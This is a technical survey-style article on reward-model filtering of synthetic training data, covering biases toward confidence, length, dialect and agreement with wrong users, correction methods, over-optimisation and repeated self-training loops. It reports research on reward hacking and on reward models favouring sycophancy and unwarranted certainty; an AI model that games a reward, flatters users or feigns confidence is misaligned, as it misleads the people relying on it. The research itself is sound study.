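Fein and colleagues tested the effect of a confident tone by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and leaving the rest of the wording almost unchanged. They used questions from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and maths. A reward model that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

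All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A filter with this preference would remove many honest expressions of doubt, and a model trained on what remained could learn to sound certain without reason.

### Agreement with the user

The same researchers also tested what happens when the user suggests an answer. They used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer couldn't explain any agreement with a wrong suggestion.

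| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong (%) | Agrees when the user is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Ai2 Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

Ideally, the second column would be 0% and the third 100%. The Ai2 model nearly always agrees with a user who is right, but it also agrees with most users who are wrong. The OpenAssistant model agrees about 60% of the time in both cases, so its answers seem unstable when the prompt changes, which isn't quite the same as flattery. Even the best model in the table agrees with a wrong user almost a quarter of the time on questions it can answer.

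When a simulated user in a synthetic conversation states a false belief, the reward model may score agreement higher than a correction, even though the correction is more useful to train on.

### Dialect and familiar styles

Reward models are also less accurate on some varieties of English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), using rules to convert the prompts and responses in 1,843 RewardBench examples without code from mainstream English to AAL. When "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model switched from preferring a refusal to preferring a response that gave a PIN.

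Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), all 17 also scored responses in mainstream English higher than the same responses in AAL.

The conversion may account for part of this, because it also changed spellings to reflect pronunciation, and AAL speakers had rated text from this method only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. But those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models aren't trained to score.

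The loss of accuracy is a fault whichever dialect the response should use. Whether a chatbot should answer in the user's dialect is less clear. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot less desirable than one that used standard English.

A reward model can also favour the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how typical 4,800 responses were of each of ten language models, relative to the others. The correlation between typicality and reward score averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models it was 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. In a dataset that combines responses from several language models, such a bias could raise the scores of one model's text regardless of its quality. The Skywork developers suspected a similar bias when they lowered ArmoRM's scores for responses from the smallest Llama model.

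### What a small length bonus does to a dataset

Suppose a pool of responses averages 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and that quality is unrelated to length. Both follow bell curves. A reward model measures quality perfectly, on a scale where one standard deviation is one point, but adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. The correlation between score and length is then

$$\rho = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2}} = 0.196$$

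The top tenth of a bell curve is on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The average length of the kept tenth is therefore

$$300 + 1.755 \times 0.196 \times 100 \approx 334 \text{ words}$$

Without the bonus it would be 300. The share of kept responses longer than 400 words rises from 16% to 25%. Average quality falls only from 1.75 to 1.72 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who checked only quality would probably not notice the problem. But a model trained on this data learns to write longer responses, as happened when Magpie deliberately kept the longest ones.

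Fein and colleagues found a stronger bias in the OpenAssistant model, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with response length on RewardBench 2. A correlation that high would make the kept responses in this example over 100 words longer than average.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each character or token. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a commonly used version:

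$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.001 \times \text{number of characters in } y$$

The length penalty subtracts half a point for an extra 500 characters, which is small for a pairwise model whose scores range over dozens of points. ArmoRM's scores typically differ by only 0.02 to 0.10, so the penalty for an extra 100 characters would outweigh most differences in content. The penalty therefore has to be scaled to the reward model. It also penalizes useful detail as much as padding, and ArmoRM's built-in verbosity correction has the same problem.

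*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* proposes estimating how score varies with length across a large set of responses, then subtracting the part of each score that length predicts. This avoids choosing a penalty by hand and allows the effect to vary with length. But long responses may score well because they are better, and the estimate can't separate this from a bias toward length.

Fein and colleagues remove the bias from inside the reward model. They average the network's final vectors for padded responses, subtract the average for unpadded ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the vector *h* of every response before the network computes its score:

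$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

They built a direction for hedging in the same way. The method reduced both biases, and when they removed the directions for length, hedging and answer position together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for agreement with the user. Reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks, probably because the network represents agreement and correctness in overlapping ways.

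### Correcting the training data

Another approach is to train on pairs in which only the rejected response has the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. Further training on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed RewardBench scores. The largest improvements were for vagueness and jargon.

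However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models hadn't overvalued either feature to begin with, so training on the new pairs overcorrected. The added feature always appears in the losing response, so the models learn to penalize it rather than ignore it.

Robust reward model training (RRM), a 2025 method cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, targets features that raise a score regardless of the prompt. It adds training pairs that include responses to other prompts. For example, a long, well-formatted guide to growing tomatoes may be paired with a relevant answer to a question about tax and labelled the worse response. Such pairs train the reward model not to score a response highly for its presentation alone. RRM doesn't need a list of biases in advance, but it helps less with features that depend on the prompt, such as agreement.

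Causal methods estimate how much a score would change if only one feature changed. One such method, the double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gives stronger evidence of bias than a correlation between length and score, but it depends on the rewriting model changing nothing else important. Preference pairs alone can't show which features matter to people, because many reward functions fit the same choices. To identify those features, researchers also need controlled changes, trusted labels or further assumptions.

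Better labels have produced the largest gains on RM-Bench. The main Skywork V2 models were trained on 26 million curated pairs. Language models did most of the labelling, guided by people. In an early test of one round of curation, curation by a language model alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The annotators did best when they could use search engines and strong language models to check their judgements.

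Reweighting existing pairs is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model and estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change its loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons in RM-Bench. They then retrained the model with weights meant to trade Easy accuracy for Hard accuracy. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so the average barely changed. Because they used RM-Bench to choose the weights, RewardBench 2 is the more independent test, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points.

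A second version set separate targets for each area of RM-Bench. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the overall average by 1.7, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. The loss on Easy comparisons isn't necessarily a flaw, since part of the original accuracy there came from rewarding presentation. In ordinary data, though, good presentation and good content often go together, so ignoring presentation discards useful evidence about content.

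### When one correction creates another bias

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing one bias can strengthen selection for another, because features such as length, hedging and flattery tend to occur together in some responses and separately in others.

Suppose a reward model starts with a quality score that has a standard deviation of 1, then adds 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.3 for each standard deviation of confidence. Quality is unrelated to either feature. Suppose also that longer responses contain more hedging, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. The top tenth of responses by total score would then average 0.25 standard deviations above the mean in both length and confidence.

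Now the developer removes the length bonus. The confidence bonus is still 0.3, but the top tenth of responses is now 0.50 standard deviations more confident than average, twice as much as before, and 0.25 standard deviations shorter. The length bonus had partly offset the preference for confidence by favouring responses that hedged. Testing the reward model's reliance on each feature would show the length bonus gone and the confidence bonus unchanged, so the fix would appear to have worked.

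Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a Skywork V2 reward model and a penalty on the number of tokens. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty, which subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens. Each result is an average of four runs.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
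|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The preference for confidence may not have caused the loss of accuracy, since a model trained to be brief may leave out reasoning that helps it answer. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model.

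A length penalty could also favour flattery. In a separate test, eight language models responded to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Among the 14,375 responses, those that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and prompt. However, flattery didn't change significantly in the reinforcement learning experiment.

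Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed test set can't always reveal the problem. They construct four cases that differ only in the language model that writes the responses. All four give identical results on the test set, even for an evaluator who knows the true quality of every response. Optimising against the corrected reward model leads to a clean success in the first case, a success with side effects in the second, a new bias in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth. The proof shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

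The correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* has a related problem because it estimates the effect of length across all prompts together. Suppose two responses to a simple question have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two responses to a complex question have 500 and 600 words and both score 3. Across the four responses, the score rises by about 0.47 per 100 words, although length makes no difference within either prompt. Subtracting that trend puts the shorter response to each question 0.47 points ahead, so best-of-n selection would always choose it.

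This happened when Lamparth and colleagues tested the method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and score across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the four strongest reward models ended up with a bias against length, which for three of them was larger than their original bias. After best-of-n selection, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others.

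Removing a direction from inside the reward model worked better here. In Fein and colleagues' own test with 64 responses per prompt, this reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Many didn't measure the quality of the responses produced by optimising the corrected scores, and none measured the confidence of those responses. The researchers recommend testing a corrected reward model through best-of-n selection or short training runs, using responses from at least two language models, and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. A developer filtering synthetic data can do much of this without training anything, by comparing the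 responses kept before and after the correction.

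## What goes wrong when only the top scores are kept, or selection is repeated?

Keeping only the highest-scoring responses raises average quality, but it also favors responses that the reward model overrates. It can remove rare topics, hard tasks and unusual wording. These effects build up when a model trained on the selected responses generates the next pool of responses.

### Why top scores overstate quality

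Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error, where "quality" is whatever the developer wants the score to measure. Quality and error are independent, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. As in the earlier example on length, the kept tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48. On average, quality and error each contribute 1.24 of this. If the scores had no error, the kept tenth would have an average quality of 1.755.

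The errors averaged zero before selection. But a response can reach the top tenth by being good or by being overrated, so in the kept set the errors no longer cancel. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell curves, which for means of zero is

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

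With equal variances, a stricter filter still raises quality, but only by half a point for each extra point of score. Keeping the top hundredth of responses raises average quality to 1.88. Responses of below-average quality make up 5% of the top tenth and 0.5% of the top hundredth.

### Rare but large errors

The result changes if a reward model's errors are sometimes extreme, which almost never happens when errors follow a bell curve. Suppose the model scores 999 out of 1,000 responses perfectly but adds between 10 and 1,000 points to the remaining one, regardless of its quality, because of some odd feature of the text.

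| Share of the pool kept | Overrated responses among those kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The strictest filter does no better than random selection. The fault would hardly show on a benchmark of response pairs, where it lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They consider what happens to the responses scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the error in the scores has a heavy tail, meaning roughly that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the kept responses falls back to that of the whole pool. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.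 Both results assume that error and quality are independent, but Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, Starling and one from OpenAssistant. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, but didn't clearly have a heavy tail. This is mildly reassuring, but the models are old, and a light tail in the scores only suggests a light tail in the errors.

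Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with a fixed upper limit would prevent the problem in reinforcement learning. It wouldn't help a filter, because rescaling the scores to fit a fixed range doesn't change their order.

### How strongly best-of-n selects

The usual measure of how far selection changes a model's output is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the selected responses have the same distribution as the original ones. For best-of-n selection, let *u* be the share of the generator's possible responses that a given response outscores. A single random response is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1, while the best of *n* has the density *n u^(n−1)*. The divergence is therefore

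$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

using natural logarithms. This is exact if no two responses tie, and an upper bound otherwise.

The divergence *K* also limits how much selection can raise average quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain from any method is at most σ√(2*K*). The table compares this limit with the gains from a perfect scorer and from the half-error scorer described above, in standard deviations of quality.

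| n | Divergence | Limit on the gain | Perfect scorer | Half-error scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 1.66 |

Going from 5 samples to 64 takes about 13 times as much computation and doubles both the gain and the average error of the selected responses.

### Over-optimisation

More selection always helps in the bell-curve example, but Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that with real reward models it eventually does harm, which they called over-optimisation. Measuring this with human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked their gold scores. Because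 the experiment uses the gold score as its measure of quality, it leaves out any difference between the gold model and real people.

As selection became stronger, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation.

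With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the best-of-*n* gain is 0.74 at *n* = 5 and 1.15 at *n* = 64. It peaks at 1.25 when *n* is about 1,400, then falls to 1.16 at *n* = 60,000.

Independent bell-curve noise can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

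Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached for each number. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well. The safe amount of selection therefore depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on, and grows slowly as that data increases.

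Keeping *n* small may not prevent over-optimisation if the reward model is bad enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 12,600 responses per prompt. Over-optimisation was worse when the proxy had noisy labels or less training data, and in some cases the true reward fell from the start.

### Selecting once is not the same as optimising a model

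Choosing training data once, with *n* = 5, is much milder than optimising a model against the score for thousands of steps. The generator wrote every response in the dataset without being optimised for the score, and best-of-5 selection can make a response at most five times as common as before. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the last step produced, so the model can end up writing text that the original would practically never have written. Nobody has tested the reward model on such text.

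In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried both with the same reward model. A 1-billion-parameter language model summarised Reddit posts, and an LLM judge compared its summaries with human-written ones.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 25.6 | 0 |
| Best of 64 | 32.0 | at most 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence | 40.2 | 9.2 |
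| Reinforcement learning without the penalty | 7.2 | 192.6 |

Best-of-n selection would need about 10^84 samples per prompt to reach a divergence of 192.6. The comparison is rough, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. The table also shows that reinforcement learning did best of all when the penalty limited it, and that the trouble came from optimising without a limit.

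A developer who selects preference pairs cautiously can still over-optimise when training on them with DPO, because that training also takes many steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

### What else the filter removes

A filter can make a dataset narrower even if the scores are accurate. Suppose 5% of a pool concerns tax law, and responses on tax law score one standard deviation lower on average because the questions are hard. If a developer keeps the top half of the pool, tax law makes up 1.7% of what remains. If they keep only the top tenth, it makes up 0.6%. The share of any task that the generator does badly shrinks in the same way, so the model gets less practice on the tasks where it most needs it. This happened when Meta's strict filter removed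 difficult coding prompts.

*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) measured how closely selected subsets resembled the full dataset. Random subsets were the closest match for every dataset, model and subset size tested, and subsets chosen by difficulty scores covered the data less well. Difficulty scores aren't reward scores, but selecting by any score that differs between topics can reduce coverage in this way.

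The loss of diversity isn't always large. *H-MSAE* (2026) compares selections of 50,000 examples on an automatic quality score and on effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the examples vary. Compared with random selection, a method based on topic tags raised average quality from 3.85 to 4.05 and lowered effective rank only from 156 to 154.

The effect on wording is harder to assess, because best-of-n selection reduces variety among the responses to one prompt but may leave the dataset as a whole just as varied. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) divided the number of different words by the total number of words, before and after a reward model chose the better of two responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio rose slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103 with one watermarking scheme and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another, so there was no loss of vocabulary,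 at least with only two candidates. However, the ratio doesn't capture repeated ideas or sentence patterns, and it tends to be higher for shorter texts.

Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, show how much length can interfere with selection for diversity. They had language models write short stories and then redraft them with less repetition. When an existing method selected preference pairs for diversity, the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. Deshpande and colleagues required the redraft to have a higher ArmoRM score, more varied wording and a length within five words of the original. For each model, they trained on 3,000 of 200,000 candidate pairs. A developer can therefore select for both quality and variety, but has to discard most of the pairs.

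Optimising for preferences may also increase useful variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only different outputs that are good enough to use. By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models, because many more of their outputs were good. But their good outputs repeated one another more often than those of models with only supervised fine-tuning. This fits what one would expect from a filter, since discarding broken responses removes little variety, while choosing among acceptable ones may remove more.

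### Repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the cycle, as Meta did over six rounds for Llama 3. They train the model on the selected responses, generate a new pool with it, and use the reward model to select again. If the model learned to reproduce the selected responses exactly and the reward model stayed the same, two rounds of best-of-5 selection would equal one round of best-of-25, and six rounds would equal best-of-15,625. The divergence would grow from 0.81 after one round to 8.66 after six. Repeating mild selection can therefore have the effect of strong selection, although in practice models imitate imperfectly and developers change the reward model and add other data.

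Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. In each round, a model generates *K* samples, and a curator picks one with a probability proportional to *e^r*, where *r* is the reward. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. When *K* is very large, the distribution after *t* rounds is

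$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty of weight 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, gives the same result, so each further round is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, and the curator's reward is 0.5 higher for one of them. That style's share rises to 62% after one round, 92% after five and 99% after ten.

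For any *K* of 2 or more, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward approaches the highest value the original model could reach, and the variance of the reward goes to zero. If many responses share the highest reward, the model keeps all of them in their original proportions. But a reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, so small differences unrelated to quality, such as slightly higher scores for lists, would eventually determine which responses remain.

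The proof assumes that the reward is bounded and never changes, and that each new model learns the curated distribution perfectly. The researchers also ran an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. The reward was an image classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and over ten rounds the class proportions became more and more unequal. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed about equally common, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

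That experiment directly measured diversity after repeated reward filtering, but it used images. For text, *No Model Required* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a model was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own output. In those experiments, variety in sentence structure fell fastest, and creative tasks were affected most.

Real data helps, but the theoretical guarantee applies only when the synthetic share is small. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the divergence from the real data stays bounded if curated synthetic data makes up less than 1/*K* of the total. With *K* = 5 and a synthetic share of 10%, the divergence never exceeds 0.59, however many rounds follow. Few modern chat datasets have so little synthetic data. NVIDIA's dataset for Nemotron-4, for example, was more than 98% synthetic. The loop may well be stable at higher shares, as it was with the photographs, where one third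 of the data was synthetic.

Later papers relax the other assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data doesn't protect the loop if someone curates the synthetic data maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model, and names drifting preferences as a risk in addition to loss of diversity.

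### When imperfect selection is good enough

Training on unselected synthetic data can leave a model worse than the one that generated the data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse, and in *Beyond Model Collapse* they asked how accurate a filter must be to prevent it. Quality here means correctness, or closeness to a known answer.

Suppose a share *p* of the synthetic answers is wrong, and the filter keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. The kept data then contains correct and wrong answers in the ratio (1 − *p*)φ to *p*ψ. Correct answers are the majority if

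$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

If a filter keeps 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, most of what it keeps will be correct as long as fewer than 80% of the original answers are wrong. When 70% are wrong, for example, about 63% of the answers it keeps are correct.

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier trained on unlimited data becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and always wrong above it. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and a filter that judges each example independently. A bare majority of correct answers is enough in this setting because the classifier draws one straight boundary through all the data and can't learn individual errors. A language model can learn them, so a dataset with 40% wrong answers may still harm it.

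Their experiments show less abrupt effects. A small transformer learned to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, and its answers were within 1% of the correct values 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers was worse. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. A filter that kept every correct answer and up to about half of the wrong ones also produced a model that was better than the original.

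The other experiment is closer to ordinary synthetic data. Llama 2 summarised news articles, and the researchers kept the summaries that a language model found most predictable. When Llama 2 was the judge, training on the summaries it selected produced a better model than the generator. When the judge was Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, the result was about as good as with random selection. So a stronger model isn't necessarily better at filtering another model's text. But neither judge was a reward model, and predictability is a poor measure of quality. Part of the benefit came from new articles that the generator hadn't trained on.

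These results are compatible with those of Ferbach and colleagues, because a filter can keep answers correct while making them more alike. The experiments on collapse also covered only one round of training on selected data, so they don't show how errors that pass the filter would build up over several rounds.

### Ensembles

The simplest remedy for overrated responses is to average the scores of several reward models. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, the average of *k* models has an error variance of

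$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

In the example at the start of this section, four models with independent errors would raise the average quality of the top tenth from 1.24 to 1.57. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would raise it to 1.38, and no number of models could raise it above 1.43.

Reward models are likely to share errors because many of them learn from the same preference data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. A stricter ensemble uses the lowest of the models' scores, so a response must score well on every model. This guards against one model's rare large error, but it could also remove unusual responses just because the models' scores differ.

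### Pessimistic reward models

A pessimistic reward model gives lower scores to responses it has little evidence about. Xu, Kang and colleagues train one by having the current reward model pick the best of 64 responses, then lowering the scores of these picks relative to ordinary responses. They also train it to keep predicting the original preference data, which stops it from marking down responses that people are known to like.

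In the summarisation test, this raised the win rate of best-of-64 selection from 32.0% to 39.2%. The advantage shrank from about 10 points with 16 samples to under 3 with 128. It also let reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty reach 40.8% instead of collapsing to 7.2%. An ordinary reward model with the penalty reached 40.2%, so the older remedy worked about as well. The gain looks worthwhile for choosing data by best-of-n, but the models had only 1 billion parameters.

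### Milder thresholds and quotas

Keeping more of the pool preserves more variety but lets in more bad responses. In the bell-curve example, keeping the top half instead of the top tenth lowers average quality from 1.24 to 0.56 and raises the share of below-average responses from 5% to 25%.

One compromise is to take half the data from the top scores and the rest at random. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), which scored examples by their estimated training value, found that this beat taking only the top scores in three of five instruction-tuning setups, which is weak support for mixing in random examples. A softer version of best-of-n picks a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. In the tests in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, this version could match the peak of ordinary best-of-n and largely avoid the later decline, but only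 with a well-chosen setting.

Quotas, such as keeping a top percentage of each category, are a more precise way to protect rare topics than lowering the threshold. If tax law made up 5% of the data, it would keep that share. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) sets quotas for groups of instructions with similar meanings. *H-MSAE* instead gives each further example less credit for covering the same content, and its selection had both the highest average quality and the highest effective rank of the methods compared. Neither approach corrects the scores, so overrated responses can still be chosen over better ones in their group.

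### Fresh human data

New human labels address the cause of over-optimisation because they can cover the kind of response that selection now favours. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, and training a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Splitting doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of α.

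*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the effect of repeating RLHF for four rounds. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled new responses in place of human annotators. Over-optimisation decreased but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains became smaller after the third round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. The language model had only 410 million parameters, and real annotators would make errors that the simulated one didn't.

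A developer who only filters data can spend less on human labels by having people rate a random sample of the responses that survived the filter, where overrated responses are concentrated. In the bell-curve example, the kept tenth has an average score of 2.48, but the ratings would show that its average quality is only 1.24.

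## Does higher-scoring data train a better model?

Higher-scoring data often trains a better model, but the link is weaker than the design of many filters implies. Reward scores can separate good response generators from poor ones, and responses with very low scores seem to make worse training data. Among decent responses, a higher score adds little. In one series of maths experiments, the solutions with the highest average score produced the least accurate model, at least with one training method. In this section, "quality" means how useful data is for training, which researchers measure with either an LLM judge or tests that have definite answers.

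### Comparing response generators

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), several of whom also developed Magpie, tested whether stronger models make better response generators. They compared 20 generators from seven model families. In the main comparison, 19 of them responded to the same 100,000 Magpie instructions, and the researchers trained five base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of responses. They scored each trained model by averaging its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard, both of which use GPT models as judges.

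The researchers also scored the responses with ArmoRM and two Skywork reward models. Average reward rose with the generator's size in every model family except one, but training on the larger model's responses didn't always give better results. Responses from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave better results than those from the 27-billion-parameter version for four of the five base models. Responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also gave better results than those from the 405-billion-parameter version for four of the five.

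Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. With Gemma 2 2B as the base model, results for the two Llama generators differed by 0.1 points. When Xu and colleagues trained another base model on different random samples of the same data, its results had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest generator gave the best results for four of the five base models. Size is therefore an unreliable guide, but there's no general rule that larger generators are worse.

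The table shows how well several measures of the responses predicted the order of the generators, averaged over the five base models.

| Measure | Rank correlation with training results |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM score | 0.57 |
| Response length | 0.59 |
| Skywork score, 8 billion parameters | 0.80 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 0.84 |
| Skywork score, 27 billion parameters | 0.87 |
| Compatibility-adjusted reward | 0.89 |

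ArmoRM predicted the results no better than a count of tokens did, while the larger Skywork model predicted them well. The usefulness of the average score therefore depends heavily on the reward model. Instruction-following difficulty, which needs no reward model, did better than two of the three reward models. The wide range of generators raises all these correlations, since it's easy to predict that a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters will do worse than one with 72 billion.

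### Adjusting the score for the model in training

Xu and colleagues think the larger generators sometimes did worse because their responses were a poor match for a small base model, much as a college textbook is a poor match for a primary school pupil. They measure this with the base model's average loss on the responses before training. A low loss means the model already finds such text fairly predictable. Their compatibility-adjusted reward is

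$$\text{CAR} = \frac{\bar r}{1+\beta L}$$

where *r̄* is the average reward of a generator's responses, *L* is the base model's average loss on them, and β sets how much the loss counts.

Suppose one generator's responses have an average reward of 12 and a loss of 0.8, and another's have a reward of 11 and a loss of 0.6. With β at 0, the first generator ranks higher because only the reward counts. With β at 3, the value Xu and colleagues used, the first scores 12/3.4 = 3.53 and the second scores 11/2.8 = 3.93, so the second ranks higher. The two tie when β is 0.625.

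The adjustment raised the average correlation only from 0.87 to 0.89. Most of the gain came from one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, for which the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.81. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell slightly. With the smaller Skywork model, the average correlation was 0.798 with the adjustment and 0.804 without it. A developer with a good reward model would lose little by using the plain average. The adjustment's free parameter also makes a small improvement less convincing, because someone can tune it until the ranking fits results they already know.

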